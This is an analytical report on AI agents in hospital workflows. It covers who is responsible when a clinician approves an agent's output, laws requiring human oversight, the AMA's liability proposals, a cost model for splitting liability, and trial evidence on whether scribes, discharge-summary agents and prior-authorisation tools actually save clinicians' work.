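Suppose the cardiologist approved the request with the old scan. If the screen showed the scan's date and the cardiologist had a few minutes for each request, blaming the cardiologist is at least partly fair. If the screen showed only the agent's summary and 50 requests were waiting, the cardiologist is in a moral crumple zone despite having clicked "approve". A single missed error is weak evidence of carelessness, since each error in the simulation with AI-drafted messages got past most of the doctors.

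If the hospital asked a cardiologist only to monitor the agent by checking a random 10% of its answers, the cardiologist would probably miss any given bad answer. It is fair to hold the cardiologist responsible for skipping the checks or ignoring a pattern in them. Whoever decided that 10% was enough is responsible for a bad answer outside the sample.

The clearest case is a cardiologist who was never shown the request, but whose name is on it because they ordered the scan. They made no decision about the attachment that anyone could judge. This is level A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, so whoever gave the standing permission should be responsible for the action. The cardiologist still has ordinary duties to the patient, such as noticing at the next visit that the MRI never happened.

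### What the law requires of a person

Some laws about AI and human involvement require a person to make the decision, some require that a person be able to intervene, and some require only disclosure.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | A person able to intervene | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
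| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people | A human decision, with exceptions | Since May 2018 |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on decision support | Makers of clinical software | No human decision, but software that a professional can't check is usually a medical device | Current guidance dates from January 2026 |
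| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers that the state regulates | A human decision before a denial on medical grounds | Since January 2025 |
| Medicare's WISeR model | Companies that review requests for Medicare in six states | A human decision before a refusal | Since January 2026 |
| California's AB 3030 | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices | Disclosure, unless a professional has reviewed the message | Since January 2025 |

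Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each action, except that two people must confirm certain biometric identifications.

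These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the EU's amendments that year postponed them. They now start in 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triaging emergency patients, and in 2028 for AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices. The MRI agent probably falls in neither group, because it handles paperwork and doesn't decide who gets care.

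In *Balancing Innovation and Control*, Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) want oversight under the Act to be proportionate to the possible harm to patients, and don't think a person has to check every output. That is sensible, but they also describe human-in-the-loop systems as a safeguard against automation bias. The person in the loop is the one who has the bias, so adding a person can't cure it. Article 14 more realistically treats the bias as something the overseer needs help with.

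Article 22 of the GDPR is older and in one respect stricter. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data, and generally require explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

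European data protection authorities say a decision is "solely" automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it is meaningfully involved. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose staff nearly always accept an AI model's recommendations might be making automated decisions, even if a person approves each one.

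In the United States, whether the FDA treats software as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional can check its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions about care. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In January 2026 the FDA slightly relaxed its approach by saying it didn't intend to enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

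An agent that starts a treatment by itself would have trouble meeting those conditions, because it no longer supports a professional's decision. The MRI agent is outside the FDA's rules because the same law separately excludes administrative software for tasks such as billing and scheduling. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is weighing a new framework for AI-enabled devices. The agency's authority would still cover only software that counts as a device.

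The rules on denying care are the most demanding. SB 1120 forbids an insurer's AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The 1.2 seconds per claim that Cigna's doctors spent would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. In an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for health economics, the researcher Bergman explains that a president can't remove such state laws by executive order alone, since that power belongs to Congress.

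WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a federal trial in which technology companies use AI to review requests for a short list of procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, so the clinician who is supposed to check the AI's refusals works for a company that profits from them.

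California's AB 3030 requires messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health to carry a disclaimer and directions for reaching a person. A message needs no disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. This exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone review the messages, but also a reason to count a very quick look as a review. In the simulation, the patients of the doctors who sent faulty drafts would have received dangerous advice with no sign that AI had written it.

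Both American rules on denials restrict what a machine may refuse, but not what it may grant or request. If the hospital's agent drops the MRI request after a refusal, the effect on the patient is the same as a denial. None of the American rules in the table would prevent this, so the hospital has to write its own rule.

### The American Medical Association's framework

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a governance framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Its main principle is that agents must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. According to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), the framework contains four questions about which tasks agents may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for their actions. Bruce describes the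 questions as a guide to liability and licensure.

The AMA's policy is that AI can't be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". A licence gives authority to a professional and can be revoked on the public's behalf. An agent without one has to act under someone else's authority, so there should always be a licensed person or organisation to hold responsible, unless a state suspends the requirement, as Utah did when it waived parts of its prescribing law.

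An AMA issue brief later that month divided liability among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argued physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. Developers would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and hospitals, insurers or vendors that require staff to use a product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

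This is in some tension with the AMA's other demands. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA insists on preserving physicians' core responsibilities as AI becomes more capable. It also wants physicians to review AI coverage decisions. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* quotes Philip Bernard, who chairs the association's committee on AI, asking for a physician "actively engaged in any kind of clinical decision making." So the AMA wants physicians to keep the authority and lose some of the liability. These aims are compatible if answering for a decision means explaining it and putting it right, while someone else pays the damages. But the AMA represents the people who would otherwise be sued, so its proposal deserves the same suspicion as a vendor's.

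A lot would also depend on the words "as intended". If a developer's instructions tell the doctor to verify every output, a doctor who misses an error hasn't used the product as intended, and the shield would protect almost nobody.

### Who should pay

Liability gives whoever bears it a reason to prevent harm, but each party can prevent only some kinds.

| Who pays | What they have reason to do | What can go wrong |
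|---|---|---|
| The approving clinician | Read carefully and refuse doubtful requests | The clinician can't change the software or the workload, and may refuse too much |
| The employer | Test the agent, improve the approval screen and allow enough time | The employer may blame its staff, and can't retrain the model |
| The developer | Fix errors that recur and state the product's limits | Clinics may stop checking, and the developer may withdraw from useful but risky work |
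| A liability insurer | Charge more for careless use and insist on logs | Policyholders may take less care, or the insurer may exclude AI altogether |

The earlier figures for 1,000 submissions show why it matters how these are combined. The agent gets 20 wrong, and each error costs $500. Reviewing everything costs the clinic $2,000 and catches 60% of the errors. Suppose the developer could also halve the errors by spending $1,500 on better testing, and that the remaining errors are no harder to catch.

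| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Errors that get through | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer tests | $1,500 | 10 | $5,000 | $6,500 |
| Clinic reviews | $2,000 | 8 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Both | $3,500 | 4 | $2,000 | $5,500 |

The total is lowest if both take precautions, the developer by testing and the clinic by reviewing. If either one bears all the losses, the other has no direct reason to take its precaution.

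Splitting the losses equally doesn't solve this, because once either the clinic or the developer acts, the other saves money by doing nothing. If the clinic already reviews every request, the developer's testing would prevent another $2,000 of losses. The developer would save half of that, $1,000, but testing costs $1,500. If the developer already tests, the clinic's review would prevent another $3,000 of losses. The clinic would save $1,500, but review costs $2,000.

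A better rule gives each party its own duty and makes it pay the full loss if it neglects that duty. The developer would then spend $1,500 to avoid paying $4,000. The clinic would spend $2,000 on review to avoid paying $5,000, which would be worthwhile even if it also had to bear the remaining $2,000 of losses. This is a good argument for the AMA's idea of distinct responsibilities, although a court would find it much harder to decide how much testing was enough than this example suggests.

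American law doesn't yet divide liability so neatly. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer can therefore sometimes create a moral crumple zone with a contract clause. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

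The European Union is moving more of the risk to developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the developer was careless. A contract can't exclude this liability. The directive covers injuries and property damage but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the clinic recover the cost of reworking a refused request.

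Contracts between hospitals and vendors can also change who pays, whatever the law decides. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from legal claims. If the hospital indemnifies the vendor, the hospital pays even when the vendor's software was at fault. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's issue brief targets these clauses. Hospitals can ask vendors to indemnify them instead, but vendors may resist, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, which also advises that the clause expressly cover claims of algorithmic bias. A small start-up's promise may be worth little unless the start-up is insured, which is a good reason for the AMA's insurance requirement.

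### Should the approving professional be liable?

The approver is often the last person who can prevent harm. If busy professionals face no consequences for approving a bad request, they have little reason to spend two minutes on it instead of two seconds, and the hospital can use the approval step for show. Professionals are also allowed to refuse. A cardiologist who can't check a letter properly shouldn't sign it, and liability is a strong reason to tell the hospital so. Patients benefit too, since they can identify the doctor who signed much more easily than the company that trained the model.

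Liability can make people try harder, but it can't help them see an error that the screen doesn't show. Most approvers also don't choose the agent, the screen or the number of requests. If they are held liable for failures that only the hospital or developer could have prevented, the hospital and developer have less reason to prevent them. Approvers may also protect themselves by rejecting good requests. In the earlier example, each correct request that the clerk wrongly held back cost $100, so holding back an extra 6% of the 980 correct requests would cost nearly $5,900, almost as much as the $6,000 that the review saves.

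Refusing to use AI may not protect a doctor either. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care, which courts use to judge whether a doctor acted reasonably, may come to include using AI. A doctor could then face a claim for following an agent's wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one.

The arguments against holding approvers liable are stronger when they lacked the means to do the job than when they had the means and didn't use them. So it seems right to hold professionals liable for failing to do a feasible review, but not for every error that gets past them. A cardiologist who could open the original note on screen and had five minutes to read it should answer for not opening it, but if the hospital allowed only 30 seconds, the hospital should answer. Negligence law already works in much this way, but to apply it, a court would need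 to know what the cardiologist saw and how much time the hospital gave them.

### What to put in writing before launch

A hospital can settle much of this in advance, before anyone is trying to avoid blame. Liu and Liu propose two documents. An automation scope of practice records what an agent may do and under which conditions, much as a hospital defines what a nurse or physician assistant may do. An autonomy safety case sets out the evidence for that authority and the risks that remain. Liu and Liu would withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it no longer apply.

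For the MRI agent, the part about responsibility could fit on one page:

| Item | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of the authorisation office answers for the agent's work; a named deputy covers absences |
| Approvals | The clerk answers for dates and attachments, and the cardiologist for the clinical claims, if the screen showed the sources |
| Unapproved actions | The owner answers for the standing permission and for the size of the sample |
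| Authority to stop | Any clerk, nurse or doctor may stop the agent without asking first; only the owner may restart it |
| Review time | Two minutes per submission, within working hours; when time runs out, requests wait |
| Records | The software keeps what the agent did, what the approver saw, who approved it and how long the review took |
| Notice | Patients hear about the agent before it handles their request, and get a number that reaches a person |
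| Vendor | The vendor reports known faults within a day and pays for harm that they cause |

The owner should be one person with a budget and the power to change how the agent works. A committee can advise, but after an accident each member can reasonably say that the others were in charge. The owner also needs enough independence to stop an agent that saves the hospital money. Tying the owner's bonus to those savings would repeat the problem with WISeR's clinicians.

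More people should be able to stop the agent than to start it. A needless stop usually wastes a few hours, while a bad agent that nobody dares to stop can send hundreds of wrong answers. The hospital should promise in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and should have staff practise stopping the agent.

Hospitals will find review time the easiest item to promise and the hardest to provide. If a hospital sets aside only 10 of the 33 hours a month that 1,000 submissions need, its staff can either review 300 properly or spend 36 seconds on each of the 1,000. Writing down the hours makes the hospital responsible for that choice. Under Liu and Liu's approach, a shortage of reviewers should also reduce what the agent may do, so that submissions stop when nobody has time to check them.

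The records need to show what was on the approver's screen at the time and which attachments the approver opened. Without that record, everyone will judge the decision with the right scan in front of them, and the mistake will look more obvious than it was. Review times can show that an approver never opened the file, but also that the approver had a hundred others to read that morning. Staff may reasonably worry that managers will use the data to rank them, so the hospital should say who may see it and for what purpose.

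The notice can be short. It might tell patients that an AI system prepares and sends the insurance paperwork for their scan, that the authorisation office is responsible for it, and which number to call if something looks wrong. This is more useful than a general statement that the hospital uses AI, because patients are often the first to notice that an approval hasn't arrived. The notice doesn't make patients responsible for catching the agent's mistakes, and a patient who never calls should be no worse off.

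## Measuring whether the arrangement saves work and is safe

The head of the authorisation office, who is responsible for the MRI agent's work, will eventually have to say whether the agent was worth having. The vendor's test results and the approval log are not enough to judge that, so the hospital needs its own measurements. It should start measuring before the agent is introduced, because it can't time the old process after replacing it.

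### What to measure, and against what

| Measure | What the hospital counts | What a narrower count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | All minutes spent preparing, reviewing, correcting, supervising and handling exceptions | Work that moves from the clerk to the cardiologist, or into the evening |
| Errors | Wrong requests that reach the insurer, as judged by someone who didn't approve them | Errors that the approver never noticed |
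| Delay | Days from the doctor's order to the insurer's answer, including the slowest tenth | A few patients who wait for weeks |
| Outcomes | Patients who get the scan they need, and patients who get worse while they wait | Requests that go out quickly and fail |
| Supervisors' workload | Interruptions, cases per hour and exhaustion | Hours saved by making the remaining ones harder |

The hospital should ideally compare requests assigned to the agent with similar requests that staff handle the old way during the same months. It should count every request assigned to the agent, including those where staff ignored the agent and did the work themselves. Otherwise the result covers only the people and cases that suited the agent.

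Whether an arrangement saves work depends on whose time is counted. Bair (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that badly used prior authorisation can delay care, add to clinicians' work and create inequities that are hard to see. A company that reviews requests with AI might halve its costs by asking clinics for more documents, but its own figures would show the saving without the clinics' extra work.

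An agent's accuracy is usually the easiest figure to get, but it leaves out everything that happens between the agent and the insurer. Suppose the hospital can choose between two agents to prepare 1,000 requests:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| Review time per request | 6 minutes, because the reviewer has to look for the sources | 2 minutes, because each claim links to its source |
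| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 30% | 80% |
| Errors that reach the insurer | 14 | 10 |
| Staff time, with 15 minutes to correct each error caught | 102 hours | 43 hours |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the less accurate agent lets fewer errors through and takes less than half the staff time. No accuracy test could reveal that difference, so the effects on people that Natarajan and colleagues want to measure matter here too.

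### AI scribes in a randomised trial

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Its main measure was the time physicians spent in their notes, as recorded in computer logs.

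| Compared with usual care | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time in notes (95% confidence interval) | 1.7% less (9.4% less to 5.9% more) | 9.5% less (17.2% less to 1.8% less) |
| Task load, on a scale of 0 to 400 | 39.9 points lower | 31.7 points lower |
| Work exhaustion, on a scale of 0 to 4 | 0.32 points lower | 0.23 points lower |

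Only Nabla clearly saved time, but the two scribes' confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so this doesn't show that Nabla is the better product. Nabla's intervals for task load and exhaustion only just include the possibility of no change. Physicians using either scribe reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

The low rate of use explains part of the small effect. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, it cut their time in notes by about a third in those visits. But physicians chose when to turn the scribe on and may have picked the visits where it helped most, so using it in every visit might save less than a third. A health system deciding whether to buy a scribe should expect the small overall saving, since its own physicians will also leave the scribe off in some visits.

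Lobentanzer (2026) compares such results with vendors' promises in *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot saved an average of five minutes per visit. In a study that compared DAX users with similar colleagues, documentation took only 5.3 minutes per patient to begin with, and DAX cut it by 46 seconds. Users' after-hours time in the record system increased, so some of the work may have moved to the evening.

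*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a much larger effect in simulated visits. Documentation took up 36.3% of a visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a drop of 69.1%. But the visits weren't significantly shorter overall, so the drop greatly overstates how much time the physicians saved.

The evidence on burnout is more encouraging but weaker. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. It had no comparison group, so a quieter month or the novelty of the scribe could have contributed. Lukac and colleagues' trial had a comparison group, but its physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who got the one they had hoped for may have answered more positively.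 *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled studies of this kind, rates the certainty of the evidence for time savings as low. It also found single studies in which sepsis alerts and AI for medical imaging increased clinicians' workload.

Time in notes can also fall because physicians sign notes without reading them. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot signed about one note in seven without editing it, and a log would record any unread note as a large saving. A hospital that measures time therefore also has to measure errors in the same notes.

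### Discharge summaries that an agent writes

A discharge summary records what happened in hospital for the patient's next doctors. Writing one can take 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University (2026). Stanford researchers built an agent to draft these summaries and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the agent writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note, then works through the other notes in order, adding what matters and tagging each new statement with its source. Finally, it looks for claims that the notes don't support and turns the tags into citations.

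The agent ran every night for ten weeks in one unit at Stanford Health Care and emailed its drafts to 11 physicians, who could use or ignore them. They used its text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%). TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the physicians assessed 100 drafts and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88 and rated one as likely to cause moderate harm if nobody edited it, though two investigators later decided it posed no risk.

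These ratings probably overstate the agent's performance. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so the worst drafts may be missing from the ratings. The study describes the omissions as identifiable during review, but it could count only the ones that physicians identified. A missing diagnosis is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is nothing on the page to object to. Even if the ratings were perfect, finding no severe errors in 100 drafts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

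The pilot didn't rate physicians' own summaries for comparison, though these also have faults. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared physicians' summaries with an AI's for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. The AI's summaries were similar in overall quality and contained more errors, but few of those errors were likely to cause harm. No physician edited the AI's drafts, so the study can't show whether physicians do better with a draft than without one.

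The physicians' average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, a change the researchers call clinically meaningful. But only ten physicians answered both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Two of the ten had higher burnout scores afterwards, and three had a higher mental load. With so few people, it's impossible to tell whether the agent or something else caused these increases. A hospital should still check its own data for physicians whose scores get worse, because the average can improve even if a minority spend their evenings correcting drafts.

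More than 65% of the physicians believed the agent saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than a summary typically took without the agent. In the logs of the seven physicians with comparable records, the typical time spent in a summary fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8 with the agent, a difference of 2.9 minutes that could easily be due to chance.

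The logs could also be wrong. They recorded time spent in the discharge summary, which may leave out the time physicians spent reading through old notes first. If the agent's draft spared them that reading, the real saving was larger than the logs show. But the drafts arrived by email, so the logs may also omit the time physicians spent reviewing them. Somebody would have to watch a few physicians work to settle this.

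Other studies also find that people misjudge time savings. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% thought a scribe had reduced their documentation time, but those physicians were no more likely than the rest to have saved any. In early 2025 the research organisation METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is little evidence about how today's agents affect speed, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating the time they save.

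The Stanford researchers suggest that the main benefit is a lighter mental load, because revising a draft is less tiring than writing one from scratch. That would explain why physicians' exhaustion fell even though the time they spent barely did. It would also mean that a hospital would be making a mistake if it gave physicians more patients based on their own estimates of time saved, since the extra work could cancel the relief.

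### Advice in Kenya, execution in China

Some of the best field evidence on advisory AI comes from Penda Health, a private chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its system, AI Consult, reads what the clinician enters in the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, all of which the clinician can ignore. An earlier study of 40,000 visits at Penda linked an almost identical tool to more complete notes and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

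In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better. They gave the system to a random 52 of 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital or a missed diagnosis.

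Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients treated with AI and 2.0% of those treated without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were distributed very unevenly across the 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital stays.

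The notes did improve. Independent physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and clinicians with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. If the researchers had measured only the notes, the system would have looked like a clear success. The typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

Reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 outputs with red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases and partly in 57.3%, and the reviewers thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6%. An agent that carried out its own advice would have acted on the good advice that clinicians set aside, but also on the 4% that reviewers considered unsafe or inappropriate, which a clinician could refuse.

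The nearest trial of AI that carries out a step itself comes from two hospitals in western China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. It takes their history, suggests diagnoses and tests, and writes a report, which is work that a primary care doctor would normally do. The trial randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist, and analysed 2,069 of them. It reports a 28.7% shorter consultation for patients who used PreA alone, but the saving looks different when we add up everyone's time:

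| Average minutes | Without PreA | With PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient talks to the chatbot | 0 | 3.51 |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Consultation | 4.41 | 3.14 |
| **Specialist's total** | **4.48** | **3.39** |
| **Patient's total** | **4.41** | **6.65** |

The specialist saves about a minute per patient, or 24%, and the patient spends over two minutes more. Patients may not mind, since they waited about half an hour anyway and rated the consultation more highly afterwards. Specialists in the trial saw 15% more patients per shift than matched colleagues who didn't take part, so the clinics seem to have used some of the saved time for extra appointments. Only 54% of the specialists thought PreA reduced their workload.

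They rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the usual reports. But the usual reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have scored higher. A nurse's one-paragraph note would have been a fairer comparison.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of 28 reports, that the trial measured neither health outcomes nor the safety of the diagnoses. Because patients who had help from staff did no better than those who didn't, Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can work without staff. El Arab and colleagues object that failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

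The review also describes an AI system that telephoned patients before medical procedures, with a registered nurse reviewing and signing off every call. This is close to an executing agent that needs approval, and the researchers tried to measure the reviewers' time. Over 1,606 calls, nurses spent an estimated 8.9 minutes on each, compared with 20 minutes for calls they made themselves. However, the 20 minutes was the nurses' own estimate, and the researchers calculated the 8.9 from the gaps between signatures, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more, some of which could have been spent on difficult cases.

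In Kenya, AI advice improved the notes but did not clearly benefit patients. In China, a chatbot that did the interviewing saved specialists' time, but its effects on health are unknown. The countries, tasks and AI models all differed, so we can't tell from these trials whether Penda's patients would have done better with an agent that acted rather than advised.

### Paperwork

Many claims about agents for billing and prior authorisation come from the companies that sell them. Measurements from a deployment at Northwell Health, a large New York health system, are more informative, although the software used fixed rules rather than AI. In *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*, Chen, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) studied prior authorisation requests for radiotherapy. The software detected each new treatment order, collected the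 relevant details, compared them with the insurer's rules and flagged missing information for staff.

Insurers initially refused 2.6% of the 2,403 cases that used the software, compared with 7.6% of 4,148 earlier and comparison cases. The median wait for authorisation fell from 4.2 to 2.8 business days. The slowest cases remained slow, and with at least one insurer, a tenth of patients still waited about three weeks.

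The study didn't assign clinics at random, and its comparison cases went back as far as 2021, so changes in insurers' behaviour may explain part of the improvement. At least one author lists the software's maker as an employer. Chen and colleagues didn't time the staff's work. Several months after the software arrived, they asked 15 users in a single survey to rate both the old process and the new one. Physicians' ratings for speed rose from 2 to 4 out of 5, but billing staff's rose only from 3 to 4.

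The hospital should test the MRI agent against the best simple alternative it could buy. If the agent cut refusals from 7.6% to 2.6%, that would be a large improvement over a clerk working by hand. But software that follows fixed rules might do just as well, and it can't invent a symptom. To justify its extra supervision, the agent should do better on the parts that rules can't handle, such as finding evidence in free text.

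AI advice has saved a small amount of time in a different kind of paperwork, the auditing of notes from outpatient mental health services. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, auditors' average review time fell from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes per note after they began to see an AI model's recommendations. They also passed slightly more notes overall, and on some items their scores changed a lot and closely matched the AI's. The time saving doesn't show whether the auditors had become more accurate or had started to defer to the AI.

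Before-and-after comparisons are common because they are easy to run. Espinosa and colleagues used one to study a Florida neurology practice whose AI system answers the phone. They compared December to February with March to May, choosing periods of similar length partly to limit seasonal effects. But matching the lengths doesn't limit those effects, since one period is winter and the other is spring. A practice could better account for the season by comparing the same months in two successive years, or by switching the system on for randomly chosen weeks.

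### What interviews can show

None of these studies followed staff whose main job had become supervising agents. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany what they thought such work would be like. The clinicians expected agents to take over scheduling, documentation and coordination and leave them with monitoring, checking and correcting, a change that one nurse described as the work shifting rather than really going away.

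Mache and colleagues use the term "second-order workload" for the work of supervising a task instead of doing it. Several people worried that watching many automated processes at once would divide their attention. They also thought an unreliable system could require so much checking and exception handling that it would save no time. Physicians tended to talk about being held responsible for a bad outcome, while nurses talked more about having to spot the problem at the bedside.

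The interviewees were mostly describing what they expected, because few of them could have used an agent that carries out whole workflows. The researchers also explained agentic AI before asking about it, and the volunteers may have had stronger views than their colleagues. Twenty-five interviews can't show how much time shifts from doing the work to checking it, or whether the total time increases.

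Interview studies can show what to measure. A hospital that had read them would log the time nurses spend finding out what the agent changed in a chart, which no measure of documentation time includes. Interviews can also help explain a puzzling result. If the three Stanford physicians whose mental load rose had described their days, we might know whether the drafts caused the increase.

### The evidence as a whole

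Three reviews from 2026 reach similar conclusions using different methods. In a short review from November, Ardic found mostly technical tests and few prospective studies, but still sees promising applications in diagnosis, workflow automation and communication with patients. The review is narrative, so it gives one researcher's reading of the field and doesn't count the studies of each kind.

In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) grade the evidence for each of the 29 agents they list. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and the other nine had only early tests. None had reached the two higher grades, which require a prospective study of the agent's effect on clinical work or a trial with outcomes that matter to patients. For several administrative agents, the only results came from vendors, including a claim that 90% of prior authorisation requests were approved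 automatically. The search ended in October 2025, before several of the trials described here.

El Arab and colleagues searched until September 2026 and found that the evidence had improved only a little. They counted a system as agentic if it took several actions towards a goal, adjusted to what it found, and used outside tools or handed cases over when needed. Of their 28 reports, 13 clearly met this definition, and only two of those covered nurses and an agent working together with real patients. PreA didn't meet the definition, so even the trial in China is only indirect evidence about agents. No report showed a lower total workload for nurses over a whole episode of care, and none tested what happens after an AI error harms somebody.

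The evidence so far doesn't establish that agents fail to save work. Technical tests come first in any new field, and the models in these trials are old (GPT-4o at Penda and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Stanford agent). Newer models probably omit and invent less, but people may well read drafts less carefully as errors become rarer.

### The missing comparisons

The most useful study still to be done would give the same workflow step to four groups: staff alone, staff with ordinary software, staff with advisory AI, and an agent. Existing studies compare each arrangement with a different baseline, usually the old process, so a hospital can't tell how much of a benefit comes from AI and how much from reorganizing the work.

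A second gap is that no trial in these reviews compares the same agent with and without a person's approval, though hospitals have to make that choice for every step. Such a trial would be feasible for low-risk requests. Suppose the MRI agent gets 2% of submissions wrong and approval cuts this to 0.8%, as in the earlier example. With the usual statistical settings, the trial would need about 1,500 submissions in each group. A hospital that sends 1,000 a month could collect all 3,000 in three months.

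Finding the errors would take the most work. Someone who doesn't know which submissions had approval would have to check all 3,000, more thoroughly than the approvers did. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours. One hospital might reasonably decline to do this, but ten hospitals that use the same agent could split the work and share the results.

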